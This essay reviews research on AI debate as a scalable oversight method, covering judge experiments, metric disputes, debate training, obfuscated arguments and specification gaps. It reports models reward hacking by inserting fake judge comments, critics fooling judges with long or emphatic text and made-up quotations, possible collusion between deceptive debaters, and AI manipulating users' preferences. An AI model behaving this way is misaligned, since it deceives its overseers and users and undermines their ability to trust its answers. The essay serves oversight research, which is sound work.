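The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, because the judge then did better in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues treat the lower figure as more reliable.

The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain which pairs benefited, since debate helped even when the larger Qwen debater was only 8.5 points better than its judge. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was about level with the judge, and the judges also tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. There were only five pairs, and the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were always present or absent together, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

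Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. The successful judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them, without rejecting noticeably more correct ones. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for a mistake.

Rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Once the judge had a specific objection to check, such as an input on which a program fails, further argument rarely changed the verdict. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three. But nobody had trained these debaters to win, so they may have rarely lied even without the threat of a rebuttal.

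Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added competition mathematics in June 2026 and reported gains over consultancy in five of eight combinations of task and models. In the three original successes, their figures also put debate 15 to 19 points ahead of showing the judge the solution with no argument. The mathematics results look weaker on that comparison. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 with the solution alone, so the apparent gain came from consultancy making the judge worse.

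The gain in the Gemini pair is close to what Valentine hoped for, since the debater could solve five times as many puzzles as the judge. However, the judges may have deferred to the critic more than they evaluated its arguments. The larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it correctly identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics make more mistakes on hard problems, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues themselves suspect "rubber stamping".

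### "A scaffolded grader"

In a comment on the post, Michael welcomed the "mild positive results" but objected to the format. If the critic can agree with the proposer, he wrote, the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a marking system with extra steps. He accepted that open consultancy was in some ways a more realistic baseline, but he thought researchers needed to test the adversarial setting for scalable oversight.

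Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format was not adversarial. At Kenton's suggestion, they had let the critic choose its side to make the comparison with open consultancy as fair as possible. They plan to train models both in this format and in the adversarial one that Michael, Khan and Arnesen used. In Elasky and colleagues' format, the debaters win or lose reward when they disagree. When they agree, they get nothing if they are right and a penalty if they are wrong.

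This gives the critic a reason to expose a bad solution. But if the judge decides who was right, as it must when nobody knows the answer, a critic that can persuade the judge to reject a correct solution still gets more reward for attacking it than for agreeing. The experiment didn't test whether judges can resist such persuasion.

Michael's objection is therefore sound. The results usefully show that a more able critic can help a weaker judge, but neither debater had a reason to get a wrong answer accepted. Letting debaters agree also creates a risk that two copies of a deceptive model could endorse the same false answer. Assigning opposite sides avoids this risk, but has the drawback that the critic must attack correct answers too, and judges in the DeepMind experiment sometimes believed such attacks. Weak judges may also find a debate hard to follow. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution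 for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did slightly worse than debate when the judges were stronger.

### Did the measure favour debate?

Michael also worried about the use of F1. For a given class, such as correct solutions, F1 combines precision P (the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right) with recall R (the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts):

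F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for correct solutions and the F1 for wrong ones. Michael worried that balanced verdicts score higher on F1 even when they are random. Consultancy makes judges agree too often, so debate could look better without making them more discerning. He gave the example of two judges who guess, one saying "correct" 50% of the time and the other 90%, and put their F1 scores at 0.5 and 0.18.

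With 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions, the scores are:

| | Says "correct" 50% of the time | Says "correct" 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 25 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 25 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1, correct solutions | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| F1, wrong solutions | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

So 0.18 is too low for macro-F1, and ordinary F1 for correct solutions is higher for the judge who agrees too much. Michael's figure comes from putting the judge's recall on correct solutions (0.9) and on wrong solutions (0.1) into the F1 formula. But his worry still applies after the correction, because macro-F1 in this example differs by about 10 points between two judges who know nothing, and the gains in question were 14 to 16 points.

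Elasky and colleagues replied that accuracy has the opposite bias in their setting, where the stronger proposers were right 55% to 78% of the time. A judge who accepted every solution in the Opus pair would be 60.8% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378. They agreed that differences in how often judges accept solutions could distort macro-F1, and checked how much of the gain this could explain. In the larger Qwen pair on code, judges accepted 79.0% of solutions in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. Random verdicts at those rates would have macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, so the bias accounts for about one point of a 14-point gain.

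They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is the share of correct solutions accepted minus the share of wrong solutions accepted. Both guessing judges in Michael's example score zero on it. Debate's advantage was significant in all five combinations where they had reported one. Michael had also asked for plain accuracies, and they replied with the differences in accuracy. On code, debate was ahead by 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair. On mathematics, it was ahead by 2.5 points for the larger Qwen pair and 5.0 for gpt-oss. These gains are smaller than most of the macro-F1 gains, but they are significant and do not depend on F1. This settles the question about the measure, but the question about the format is still open.

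### Assigned sides and human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an October 2026 study, comes closer to the test Michael wanted. Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue assigned sides on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The judges had no source text, and the debaters had no verified quotations. Each person judged a single debate, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

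Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among judges who questioned a single consultant. The debate group's improvement is encouraging, but that group started ten points lower, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages appear to correspond to 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultant group, and with groups of that size, the final difference of about nine points could easily be chance.

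The results for AI judges again depended on the model. When the researchers did not give the models a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (p = 0.068). Both models could already answer most of the questions correctly on their own, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy than the human judges' and more room to reduce it.

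## From better judging to a truthful and aligned model

Most experiments so far have tested whether debate makes judges more accurate. Michael said in his October 2024 talk that the final aim is "that you can train the models to get higher accuracy". A model in everyday use answers a question once, without an opponent or a judge. Debate helps users only if training the model with the judge's verdicts as rewards makes that answer more truthful.

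An accurate judge doesn't guarantee a truthful and aligned model, because training rewards the model for finding the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, half of them correctly, and the judge accepts all 50 correct answers and 5 of the wrong ones. The judge is right 95% of the time. But if those five wrong answers share a feature, such as an authoritative tone, the model can learn to use it whenever it doesn't know the answer, which researchers call reward hacking. The judge will then accept many more wrong answers.

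In 2023, Michael and colleagues outlined a plan in which skilled people would judge debates on many topics, an AI judge would learn from their verdicts, and debaters would train against the AI judge while people kept correcting that judge. In the 2024 talk, Michael added that models were not very good at judging or debating. He therefore expected debate training to need a lot of human feedback and as much investment as companies had put into RLHF.

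He also raised the problem that a model in training proposes its own answers, so both answers in a debate may be wrong. In the earlier experiments, one of the two was always correct. When both are wrong, rewarding the winner helps only if the judge tends to prefer the answer closer to the truth.

An audience member asked whether rewarding good debaters would also teach models to manipulate people. Michael replied that one has to rely on the other debater to point out the manipulation. The judge could also refuse to believe debaters who broke agreed rules of good faith, and the opponent could help enforce them.

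### Training with a critic

After DeepMind's mixed results in 2024, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate as a training method on competition mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human raters of RLHF. Each round of training worked like this:

1. A solver writes a solution.
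2. A critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, criticises the solution.
3. A weaker model reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. Six votes out of eight give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The judge stayed the same throughout, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. The critic always gains when the judge rejects a solution, so this setup is closer to the adversarial test that Michael found missing from the experiment by Elasky and colleagues.

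| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while reward rises |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Adding a critic closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. That is a gain of only two percentage points, but the stability may matter more, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete.

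The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the learning rate for debate and spent about half of each batch on training the critic. Some of the stability may therefore reflect slower learning.

The critic also learned to hack the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and longer, it won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The results in the table depend on keeping critiques short, and the longest limit that worked was 150 words. Even then, the critic used bold type and emphatic language, and with a weaker judge it made up quotations.

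In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable. They discard the critiques after training and keep only the solver's first answer, which they want to expose to the harshest possible criticism. But the solver and the critic are the same model, so the model people use has also practised misleading a judge. The experiment measured the accuracy of its answers, not whether it would mislead people in other situations.

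So Michael's answer about manipulation is only partly right. The opponent kept the solver from tricking the judge, but only a rule about length restrained the critic. Letting the solver reply made no difference with the normal judge, but it helped when the researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words. This is a rare case of rebuttals helping, although the solver's rebuttals also contained words in capitals and accusations.

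The experiment also bears on two of Michael's other concerns. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, reward hacking set in faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. When the researchers used the correct answers to train a critic, it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth.

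It is less clear whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this in 2026 with best-of-N selection, a cheaper stand-in for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pair. If J(a, c) is the judge's confidence in solution a after reading critique c, the ideal choice is

a* = argmaxₐ min_c J(a, c)

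which is the solution that holds up best against its most damaging critique. Without critiques, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best raised accuracy by about 20 points on visual puzzles but lowered it on programming problems. Adding a critique prevented the drop. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference, but with only 28 questions the group couldn't rule out a modest benefit.

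By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary trials that a critic that didn't train alongside the solver was no better than no critic. The two findings may be compatible. Best-of-N only picks among solutions the model would have written anyway, whereas a model in training can learn to write solutions that get past a fixed critic.

Both groups used problems with checkable answers. For legal reasoning, which is less clear-cut, *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) reports no net gain from adding a competitive reward.

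Michael had expected debate training to need many human judges, but the DeepMind experiment used none. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think people can't realistically rate work that runs to millions of tokens, so they want people to design the rules and audit the results instead. Without the continuing human feedback in Michael's plan, though, nobody corrects the judge when the debaters find new ways to fool it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also warn that debate only works if both models are trying to win, so it could fail with models that are already misaligned enough to collude.

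### Arguments that are too long to check

A debater far more capable than people might win with strategies that nobody has seen yet. Michael and colleagues concede that their human debaters may also have missed some winning strategies. This is hard to check from the transcripts, because the researchers would have to invent a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

Their remedy is to train debaters hard in dishonest roles as well as honest ones. If developers use only models already trained to be honest, a more capable model might later produce a lie that no honest debater has learned to refute.

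Researchers already know of one worrying strategy. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano organised debates between people, mostly about physics, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated argument problem and give a simplified example in *Debate update*.

Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has any prime factors smaller than itself. A quick test shows that it does, but finding them is extremely hard. The dishonest debater says it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the range into smaller parts, the honest debater has to factor the number to find the error.

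Checking a few steps at random doesn't help much. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks ten will find it only 1% of the time. The judge can't reject all long arguments either, because some true conclusions need them. And a dishonest debater can always say that an honest argument must contain an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA example to cause trouble in practice, because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different. But in their physics debates, they found no reliable way to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones.

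Michael did not mention this problem in his 2024 talk and appears to have discussed it only in the 2023 paper with his co-authors. They reported that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in their experiment. This is unsurprising with short stories, because an honest debater can usually find the false step in the text. The consultants in their error analysis who "obfuscated" evidence were hiding passages from the judge, which is a different tactic.

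Their fallback is for judges to report low confidence when they can't follow a debate, so that the method fails without misleading anyone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* offers some support for this, since highly confident verdicts after a debate were more reliable. But the judges in Michael's human debates were overconfident when they felt most certain. A judge who accepts only what a debater has proved will also miss some true answers.

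Later experiments didn't find obfuscated arguments, but Irving, one of the inventors of debate, thinks those experiments were "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He wants more debates with human participants and more datasets designed to bring the problem out.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a new set of rules in response. One debater, the prover, breaks a question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true but doesn't have to find the false one. If an argument depends on 100 independent claims all being true, and each has a 99% chance, the argument has only a 37% chance of being right. The prover can dispute an estimate, but if it can't locate the error either, it has no good way to show which estimate is wrong.

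The theorem is that an honest debater can win without needing much more computing power than its opponent, provided the problem is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. A conclusion that rests on several independent lines of evidence can be stable, but a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct is not. If the probability that each step is correct drops from 100% to 99%, the conclusion goes from certain to unlikely. The theorem therefore doesn't cover many of the long arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano.

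Irving adds that the prover must know how to answer the smaller claims, and that the two debaters must have similar abilities. Otherwise a stronger prover could use arguments its opponent can't handle. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee, under which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The protocol covers exactly the same class of stable problems.

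Oversight also gets harder as the AI's lead over its supervisor grows. A 2025 scaling study by Engels and colleagues, which Elasky and colleagues summarise, compared four oversight games: debate, the party game Mafia, a game about backdoors in code, and a war game. At a fixed gap in Elo rating between the overseer and the AI, debate had the highest success rate, but success rates in all four games fell as the AI became stronger. This decline is a reason to doubt that the upward trend behind Michael's 2024 optimism would continue with an AI far more capable than its judge.

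### Would a truthful model be aligned?

Some people argue that if debate training overcame these problems and produced a model that always told the truth, alignment would be solved, because anyone could ask the model what the right thing to do is. Michael calls this a motte and bailey, meaning that people defend a modest claim and then act as if they had established a bolder one.

The modest claim is that good oversight will lead to any conclusion a sufficiently dedicated and thoughtful person would reach, while a bolder one is that it will also give true answers about what a particular person should do. Michael doesn't think researchers have a training signal for such answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is more cautious than the argument he rejects. It describes how debate training could support the case that an AI system is safe, but only if researchers first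 solve several open problems.

Suppose a father asks an AI to find him a better-paid job but forgets to mention that he doesn't want to move to another city. An overseer who sees only his request would approve of a well-paid job 500 miles away. Michael calls this difference between what people say and what they want the specification gap.

Now suppose the AI finds a better-paid job nearby with much longer hours. The father is delighted, but if he had thought it through, he would have preferred more time with his children. Michael uses the term "idealization gap" for the difference between what people want and what they would want on reflection.

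One way to deal with the specification gap is to let users judge the AI's work during training, but Michael sees two problems. Debaters need to know a user's values to know which arguments are relevant, so one debater can't serve everyone. Training at scale also requires an AI model of the judge. Using such a model is reasonable when judges can share the same standards of evidence, but users have different goals, and the people who use the finished system may not resemble those who helped train it.

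User feedback wouldn't narrow the idealization gap, because the father would approve of the job with long hours. His ideal overseer would be the person he would become after careful reflection, and that person doesn't exist. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues similarly distinguish a supervisor's immediate wishes from what she would want on reflection. But they present this difference as part of the problem that scalable oversight should solve, whereas Michael thinks current oversight methods don't solve it.

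A truthful model would still be very useful. Barnes and Christiano argue that if a model tells its supervisors everything it knows about the consequences of a plan, they can reject dangerous plans and train the model not to make them. A truthful AI could likewise tell the father where the first job is and how many hours the second one involves, which would do a lot to close the specification gap. Michael's objection is strongest when people know the consequences and still misjudge what they want.

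Debates might even make such misjudgments worse. Michael and colleagues warned in 2023 that a debater could persuade a judge to frame a question in a way that leads to an answer against the judge's own interests. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) similarly argues that debaters can use true but selectively framed evidence to shape how a judge interprets a verdict, even when the verdict is correct.

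### Specification Sandwiching

To study these gaps, Michael proposed an experiment that he calls Specification Sandwiching:

1. A person who hasn't thought deeply about a question says what they want. The request may not express even their immediate preferences accurately.
2. An AI helps them to reflect on what they want and how to put it into words.
3. They revise the request.
4. Researchers use a scalable oversight method to align an AI with the revised request.

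For example, the AI might ask the father to describe an ordinary week in the new job. He might then ask for a job that pays more but lets him get home by six.

In ordinary sandwiching, experts can check whether the non-expert found the right answer, but nobody can check the father's answer this way. An audience member asked Michael how he would know that the new request was better. He replied that the person should be able to look back, recognise that they were mistaken, and prefer the new version.

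Michael acknowledged that an AI could manipulate someone into saying this. But he argued that anyone who thinks progress on the problem is possible has to believe that people can sometimes be right when they say it. Researchers should then work out when people would be wrong to say it, and design the process to avoid those situations.

This is a reasonable research plan, but it doesn't answer the objection. Researchers need some standard other than people's approval to find out when people are wrong to approve of a change in their preferences. Michael himself said the work would need "normative hypotheses" about which ways of changing people's preferences are legitimate and which are manipulative. If the AI lies to the father about the working hours, it has clearly manipulated him, and a debate could expose the lie. It is much harder to say what he really wants if two honest conversations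 would lead him to opposite choices, and he would be grateful afterwards for whichever one he had.
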